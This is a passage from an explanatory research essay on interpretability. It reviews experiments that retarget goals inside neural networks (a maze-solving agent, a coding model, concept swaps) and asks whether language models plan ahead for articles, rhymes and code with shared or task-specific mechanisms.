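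Wentworth responded by proposing to change only the outermost call, leaving the search free to set its own subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this architecture and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail there. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains and search to play a minor role in them.

Researchers can decode the subgoal to check whether an edit has reached only the outermost call. Suppose the network is heading from Arn to Garth and researchers change the final goal to Fenn. If the edit reached only the outermost call, a probe should find that the current subgoal is Bram or Dell, the towns on the way to Fenn. If the edit forced Fenn into every call, the subgoal will be Fenn, and the network may search for a direct road that doesn't exist. Comparing an edit at one site with the same edit at every layer would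 show how much the network's competence depends on leaving the subgoals unchanged.

### Retargeting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of retargeting in a trained agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters that moved through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would.

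The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. By looking at the activations, the researchers identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carried the position of the cheese, along with some other information that affected behaviour.

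The researchers then set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. They scored such edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because the score is a per-step average, an agent at 0.695 would follow a ten-step path without a detour only about 3 per cent of the time.

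Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. This is the comparison used for retained competence, with the cheese serving as the request. The researchers inferred that the network had other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they hadn't found, so the 11 channels fail the test of a single site. The edits also worked less well on squares far from the path to the top-right corner, so their effect depended on the situation. The result on unfamiliar goals is more encouraging, because the edits could send the agent to places where the cheese had never been during training.

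Mini and colleagues also calculated the change in activations that the cheese produced, and subtracted it. The agent then sought the cheese less, and often behaved just as if it couldn't see it. A similar edit for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. Applying both edits together produced both effects, which suggests two influences acting side by side more than a single stored goal.

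The edits may also have changed where the network located the cheese, rather than what it was trying to reach. An equivalent edit in task M would make the network treat Garth as the blue town. The network would go to Garth, but its goal would still be the blue town. Researchers could test for this by asking the edited network which town is blue, since a change of goal should not change the answer.

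The study provides no evidence about reuse, because the agent had only one task and the researchers didn't test whether it planned. In the later Craftax study, editing activations didn't redirect the agent, but transplanting weights did.

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a single policy learns to reach many target states and, by design, receives the target as an input. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) writes such a policy as π(a | s, φ(g)), the probability of action a in state s given an encoded goal φ(g), and requires φ(g) to contain enough information to choose the best actions and nothing irrelevant to reaching the goal. The changes in 11 per cent of cases show that the cheese channels don't meet the second condition. Goal-conditioned agents would be useful for calibrating the four tests because researchers know where the goal enters.

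A good goal representation may not make an agent more competent. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons usually changed both the representation and the way of learning it, so it is hard to tell which one improved performance.

### Goals that a language model reads again

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal site in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming. Each prompt asked the model to program two to four operations, such as checking a list for palindromes, in the order listed. Using simpler prompts, they selected 122 attention heads whose outputs could transfer a requested operation from one programming language to another.

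They then copied these heads' outputs from a Python program into a C++ program. When they took the outputs from the indentation at the start of the line, the model began the same operation in C++ in 96 per cent of cases, and the mean success rate was about 87 per cent. The two languages need different code, so this is good evidence that the signal has the same effect in different settings. It is weaker evidence of competence, because they used another language model to score the results, and partial implementations received credit. To measure retained competence, they would have to run the code and compare it with what the model writes on request.

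The evidence for a single site is mixed. The model still mostly wrote the right code when the 122 heads were the only ones from layer 20 upwards that could attend to the description of the next operation. But when the researchers blocked just those 122 heads from attending to it, performance did not fall sharply until they extended the block to a broader set of 250. The 122 heads are therefore enough to carry the goal, but the model can also get it in other ways.

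The study also explains why an edit might wear off. A transformer can't keep passing a state from one token to the next, because each transfer uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the goal from the prompt and compares it with what it has written so far. In support of this, they found that the model switched to a different operation when they changed what the goal heads read from the task description partway through. For a long route in task M, researchers should therefore keep the edit in place throughout the answer, or change what the network reads from the destination in the prompt.

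These prompts listed the operations in order, so the model didn't have to plan to choose the next one. The swaps show that an operation can be separated from the code that carries it out, but not that a planner can take a new goal and work out the steps.

Researchers may be able to read a representation without being able to edit it usefully. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model started to reason, probes identified with 100 per cent accuracy on unseen states whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Yet their edits to activations during the reasoning gave only limited control over the next action. Transplanting written reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect.

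The edits concerned the state of the grid and the choice of action, so they don't directly test a goal input. But in a model that reasons in writing, the text may be the most effective place to change a goal. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so an edit after that point might come too late. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* likewise found that an agent encoded a rough map with its own position and the goal, and that its representations shifted during reasoning from the map towards the next action.

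### A representation that many computations read

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tests whether many computations read the same representation. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available for reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

The researchers calculated a vector for each word in the model's vocabulary. It shows which change in an activation would, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to say that word now or later. To swap two concepts, they measured how strongly an activation points along each concept's vector and exchanged the two values:

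h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here h is the activation, V contains the two vectors, c contains the two values, and σ swaps those values. If c is (3, 0.5) for France and China, it becomes (0.5, 3), and the rest of the activation stays the same.

They made the same exchange in prompts that asked for France's capital, its main language or its continent, and the model answered for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. The exchange worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present along their vectors before the exchange.

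Many computations therefore use a common representation, though not always reliably. The researchers made the exchange at every position in the prompt and across a range of middle layers, so "site" needs a broad definition here. Those positions included the word "France", so the experiment resembled rewriting the question. Other prompts avoid this problem. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word was in the prompt. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar exchanges produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials.

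These swaps change the argument of a question, which is different from giving a planner a goal. Finding a capital and naming a language are probably separate look-ups that share an input, which resembles the case in the two-by-two table where separate planners share one goal signal. The study's closest example of a planning goal is a rhyme. The model was about to end a line with "coming fight", and exchanging "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light". The edit to the last word also changed the word before it, but this is a single example.

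The representation also had no effect on some tasks. Given a Spanish passage and asked to name a famous author in that language, the model answered García Márquez. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the representation, it answered Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same replacement. The researchers describe such tasks as automatic. Wentworth had made a similar point about people in his exchange with Shah, saying that they have a search process that can take on new goals but mostly act without using it.

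A network might likewise find short, familiar routes automatically and use the common representation only for longer ones. Retained competence would then rise with route length, whereas a stale heuristic would make it fall. Researchers could test this by exchanging "blue" and "green" in the same way in tasks M and W at every route length, then repeating the exchange while holding the shared planning components fixed. The first experiment would show whether the network reads the goal from a common representation in both tasks, and the second would show whether it passes the goal to the same planner.

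## Judging a published case: planning in language models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the same language models across several tasks, and concluded that the models don't use one circuit for all the tasks. Their study is a good case for trying out the tests, although most of their experiments concern one task at a time.

### What they count as planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans without writing the plan down only if it has an internal representation that does two things. The representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word or concept, which they call backward planning.

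A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may meet only the first condition. It may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from producing "Austin" later. But the model would probably produce "is" next whatever the capital was, in which case the representation doesn't affect that word.

The first condition excludes some earlier claims. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then replaced those activations in every layer with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, so the information the probe found had little influence on the choice.

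These conditions are less demanding than those in the Sokoban study, which also required the network to form and evaluate sequences of actions. A representation of "accountant" that causes a model to output "an" meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, even if the model doesn't compare alternatives. They call this simple planning, but it is less clear whether it is planning in the sense of working out what leads to a goal.

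### Planning one word ahead

The study covers five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the main task, the model completes a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", it has to choose "an" before it produces the noun.

Of the 458 nouns in this task, 353 take "a", so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

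In a second task, the model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The small models could subtract, since they still gave the right number when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. But they didn't use the number to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen traced the models' choices using transcoders, which extract learned features from the computation of each MLP block. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". The researchers called a feature a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

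They then set these features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, which made the correct article less likely. On prompts that it had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, which made the correct article more likely. Boosting random active features didn't help.

Almost all of the change came from nouns that take "an". In the second task, it came from answers that take "is", the rarer verb there. The models may produce the more common word by default and need the planned word only to override that default.

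A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly. The researchers tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so much of the effect must pass through later features.

The results were weaker in Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la". No model chose "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and changing the planning features had little effect, probably because few of them were active.

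A small experiment in Chinese came closer to a goal swap. Chinese uses measure words, much as English does in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. In ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned noun and boosted those from another sentence. The smallest model then produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20 per cent of cases, and the largest did so in 52.2 per cent. This shows that a goal from one sentence can change the choice of measure word in another, but both sentences belong to the same task.

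### Planning a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen took their longer task from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the last word and the words leading up to it, so this example meets both conditions.

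Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which other researchers can't examine.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. In the larger models, the circuit had most of its effect near the end of the second line, where features that detect the approaching line ending caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

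The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. This is forward planning, because a representation at the end of one line determined the last word of the next. The intervention also changed the words in between, and in these two models it changed them more than random sampling did.

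However, the different words may not prepare any better for the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the line written under steering, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. Without steering, it completed the new line with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that there was no strong backward planning.

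Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and steered them from one rhyme to another by adding an average difference between activations. They then deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, and asked the model to supply the missing word, so it could infer the rhyme only from the rest of the second line.

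In every model, the intended rhyme reappeared more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. So the wording of the second line favoured the upcoming rhyme.

The two results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the lines, which could have hidden a modest effect of the wording, and in their unsteered test the first line still pointed to the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test is better at detecting a small amount of preparation. But in most of their models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. An edit there is close to replacing the word itself, so it doesn't show that the model had settled on a rhyme before it began the second line.

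### Whether the tasks share a mechanism

Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal, since the models plan in some tasks but not in others. Successful circuits often share a broad pattern, in which features for a planned word activate features for the words that should come before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model first learns to plan in the tasks that are common in its training data and reduce its prediction error most, and that a small model may lack the capacity to learn to plan in the others.

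The table compares their experiments with the tests for reuse.

| Test | What Hanna and Ameisen did | What a claim about reuse still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in each task | Found causal evidence for "a/an" and "is/are", but little for "el/la" or for backward planning in couplets | Two tasks with good evidence and plans of varying length |
| Circuit comparison | Inspected and labelled the circuits for each task | A measured overlap, compared with random sets and control tasks |
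| Ablation | Removed planning features and tested the same task | Removing one task's components and testing the other task |
| Activation patching | Swapped features between sentences of one task, and added features from two tasks to stories | Copying a goal from one planning task into another |
| Model diffing | Compared the accuracy of base and instruction-tuned models | Comparing their circuits or weights |

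The couplets are weak evidence against a shared planner, because the models do little planning in that task. "A/an" and "is/are" are a more useful pair, because the causal evidence is good for both. The study reports no overlap measurement and no cross-task ablation or patching for that pair, even in its appendices.

Comparing the planning features wouldn't settle the question either. These features appear to represent the planned word in any context, so the features for "accountant" and for "1" would differ even if one planner used both. If the tasks share a planner, the shared part should come after these features, where the model computes which earlier word fits. The method may miss some of that part because it holds the model's attention patterns fixed while tracing a circuit.

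In the experiments closest to a cross-task patch, Hanna and Ameisen added planning features from the "a/an" task while the models processed ordinary stories. The models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the goal carried over more readily than the preparation for it.

They also took features that promoted a particular rhyming word, such as "night", before the model reached it in a couplet. These features sometimes led the larger models to produce a suitable phrase, such as "in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it. A story doesn't require planning for a particular word, so neither experiment tests whether two planning tasks share a planner.

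Comparing the base and instruction-tuned models provides some indirect evidence about whether the two tasks share a planner. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base models were better than the instruction-tuned models at choosing "an", but only the instruction-tuned models became good at choosing "is". If instruction tuning had improved a shared planner, both tasks should have benefited. The result is consistent with separate mechanisms, but tuning might instead have changed how readily the model passes each kind of goal to a shared one. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since the "is" task involves arithmetic.

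A direct test could use the English and Spanish article tasks. Many of the Spanish prompts activated features for the planned word in English, so a goal might mean the same thing in both tasks. Suppose the English prompt describes an octopus and the Spanish prompt describes a whale. The English answer begins with "an" and the Spanish answer with "la", for "la ballena". If researchers copied the octopus goal into the Spanish run, a shared mechanism should change "la" to "el", for "el pulpo". If the model wrote "an", the patch would have copied the English answer instead of the goal. The experiment needs a model that is better at Spanish than the Qwen-3 models, because swaps in those would probably fail even within the Spanish task.

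All five possibilities remain open for "a/an" and "is/are". The recurring pattern, in which a planned word activates an earlier word, is consistent with copied planners but too broad to show that the two circuits carry out the same algorithm. The circuits may be task-specific and share only support machinery. Nobody has checked whether the same attention heads or MLP blocks do the same work in both tasks or different work in each. There may also be no planner, because a model could have learned separately that "accountant" takes "an" and that "1" takes "is".

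The study makes it less likely that the Qwen-3 models use one planner wherever planning would help. They use a planned noun to choose "an", but do little to prepare for a rhyme. This is evidence only about what the models do by default, though.

### Heads that carry a rhyme

Maar and colleagues briefly compared two tasks within one model. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. They copied only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered run, at a point where the two runs favoured different next words. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the model's preference.

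In their other task, the model answered questions with nouns such as "elephant" or "whale", so it had to choose between "an" and "a" before naming the animal. The two rhyme heads contributed little to this task, and a different head several layers later seemed particularly important. Maar and colleagues take this to suggest that the tasks use distinct circuits with a similar structure. Hanna and Ameisen's recurring pattern is much the same idea, in a different family of models.

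This is closer to a test of reuse than anything in the Qwen-3 study, but still limited. Maar and colleagues give no figures for how much the rhyme heads contribute on the question task, and a full comparison would also test whether the question head matters for rhymes. The tasks also differ in several ways at once. The goal is a sound in one and a noun in the other, and the rhyme is usually several words further away.

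The heads also may not be the planning mechanism, since they carry information about the rhyme forward and later MLP blocks turn it into a preference for particular words. Two tasks could use different heads to carry information about the goal and still share the MLP blocks that use it. Late MLP blocks did determine the final prediction in both tasks studied, but those blocks may be support machinery.

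*Where's the Plan?* traces an earlier stage of rhyme planning in the larger model Gemma-3-27B. The researchers replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer, the model adopted the other rhyme in 63 per cent of its completions. In the early layers, replacing the activation at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme instead. This effect dropped at around layer 30 as the effect at the line break rose, so the rhyme information apparently moves from the word to the line break.

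Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. Copying only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break made the model adopt the other rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, which was 90 per cent of the full effect. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and patching any one of the five alone had no measurable effect.

The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. The researchers also leave open whether the transfer is a general part of planning or specific to rhyme. Moving a sound from one position to another at most supplies a goal, so even if another task used the same five heads, the two tasks could still have separate planners.

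Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for a cross-task ablation, because Maar and colleagues also found signs of planning in it outside poetry. They asked it questions such as how many keys were left, and began its answer with "Now there", so that it had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On one question whose answer was 3, steering made it write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, it never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb.

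This evidence comes mostly from that one question. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the verb in only 9.4 per cent of cases. When the answer was 1, it changed the verb in 52.8 per cent of cases but never produced the number 3. Steering can evidently affect the verb without having the corresponding effect on the number, so researchers would need stronger examples before testing whether the five rhyme heads affect this task. If removing the heads ruined the rhymes but not the verbs, the tasks would use different routes for their goals, though they might still share a planner.

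### Planning in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a small model that seems to plan on some problems but not on others of the same kind. The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They looked for features that promoted a later token, then suppressed those features at an earlier position. They called the behaviour planning if the later token then never appeared and both the next token and the tokens in between changed.

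In one task, the model had to write a program that sorted a list of pairs by their second element. When the model chose a comma, a feature for the "1" that would later select that element was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program never specified how to sort.

By these criteria, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 received neither label. The same model improvised the rhyme in the carrot couplet, where features for the rhyming word mattered only at the last moment. The variation within programming is a reason not to treat "code" as a single task in a test for reuse.

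Some ordinary disruptions may also meet the criteria for planning. A program that diverges early from the original will often lack a token that appeared in it, whatever caused the divergence. The researchers exclude nonsensical outputs, which helps, but a sensible program can still change for reasons unrelated to planning. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would show how often that happens.

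The base version of the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In some failures, planning features were present but promoted the wrong token. When calculating a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), the model had features for the correct "2" and for a misleading minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula. So instruction tuning may improve the choice of goal without building a new planner, as we would expect from the harbour experiment for a network with a goal input. But nobody tested whether the same features responded to these goals in different programs.

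### How far the results extend to larger models

Within the Qwen-3 family, planning became more common as the models grew. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed to choose "an" when few planning features were active, and boosting those features helped them choose it. This suggests that some later parts of the mechanism were already in place, and larger models may simply activate the goal more reliably. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a Qwen-3 model with 32 billion parameters on the same tasks, but they couldn't trace its features because no transcoders were available.

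Whether a model uses the line break to plan a rhyme depends on more than its size. In *Where's the Plan?*, patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, although probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Gemma-3-27B, which is smaller than both, did use the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. A result from a 14-billion-parameter model in one family therefore may not hold for a model in another family, even one only twice as large.

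Goals may also become more specific in larger models. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Many smaller models may plan only for a sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for particular words. This comparison covers very few models and only one pair of words.

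None of this, including the results at 14 billion parameters, shows whether the mechanisms for different tasks merge as models grow much larger. Hanna and Ameisen's explanation predicts that a larger model will plan in more tasks because it has more capacity, but that capacity would also let it keep a separate mechanism for each task. Wentworth's argument from compactness suggests that the mechanisms would merge, since one general planner saves more parameters as the number of planning tasks increases.

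Training may matter as much as size. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", its next input still contains the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but didn't test, that this reduces the pressure to plan and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would increase it. An informative experiment would be to train copies of one model on several planning tasks by each method, then ablate the components found for one task and measure how much performance drops on the others.
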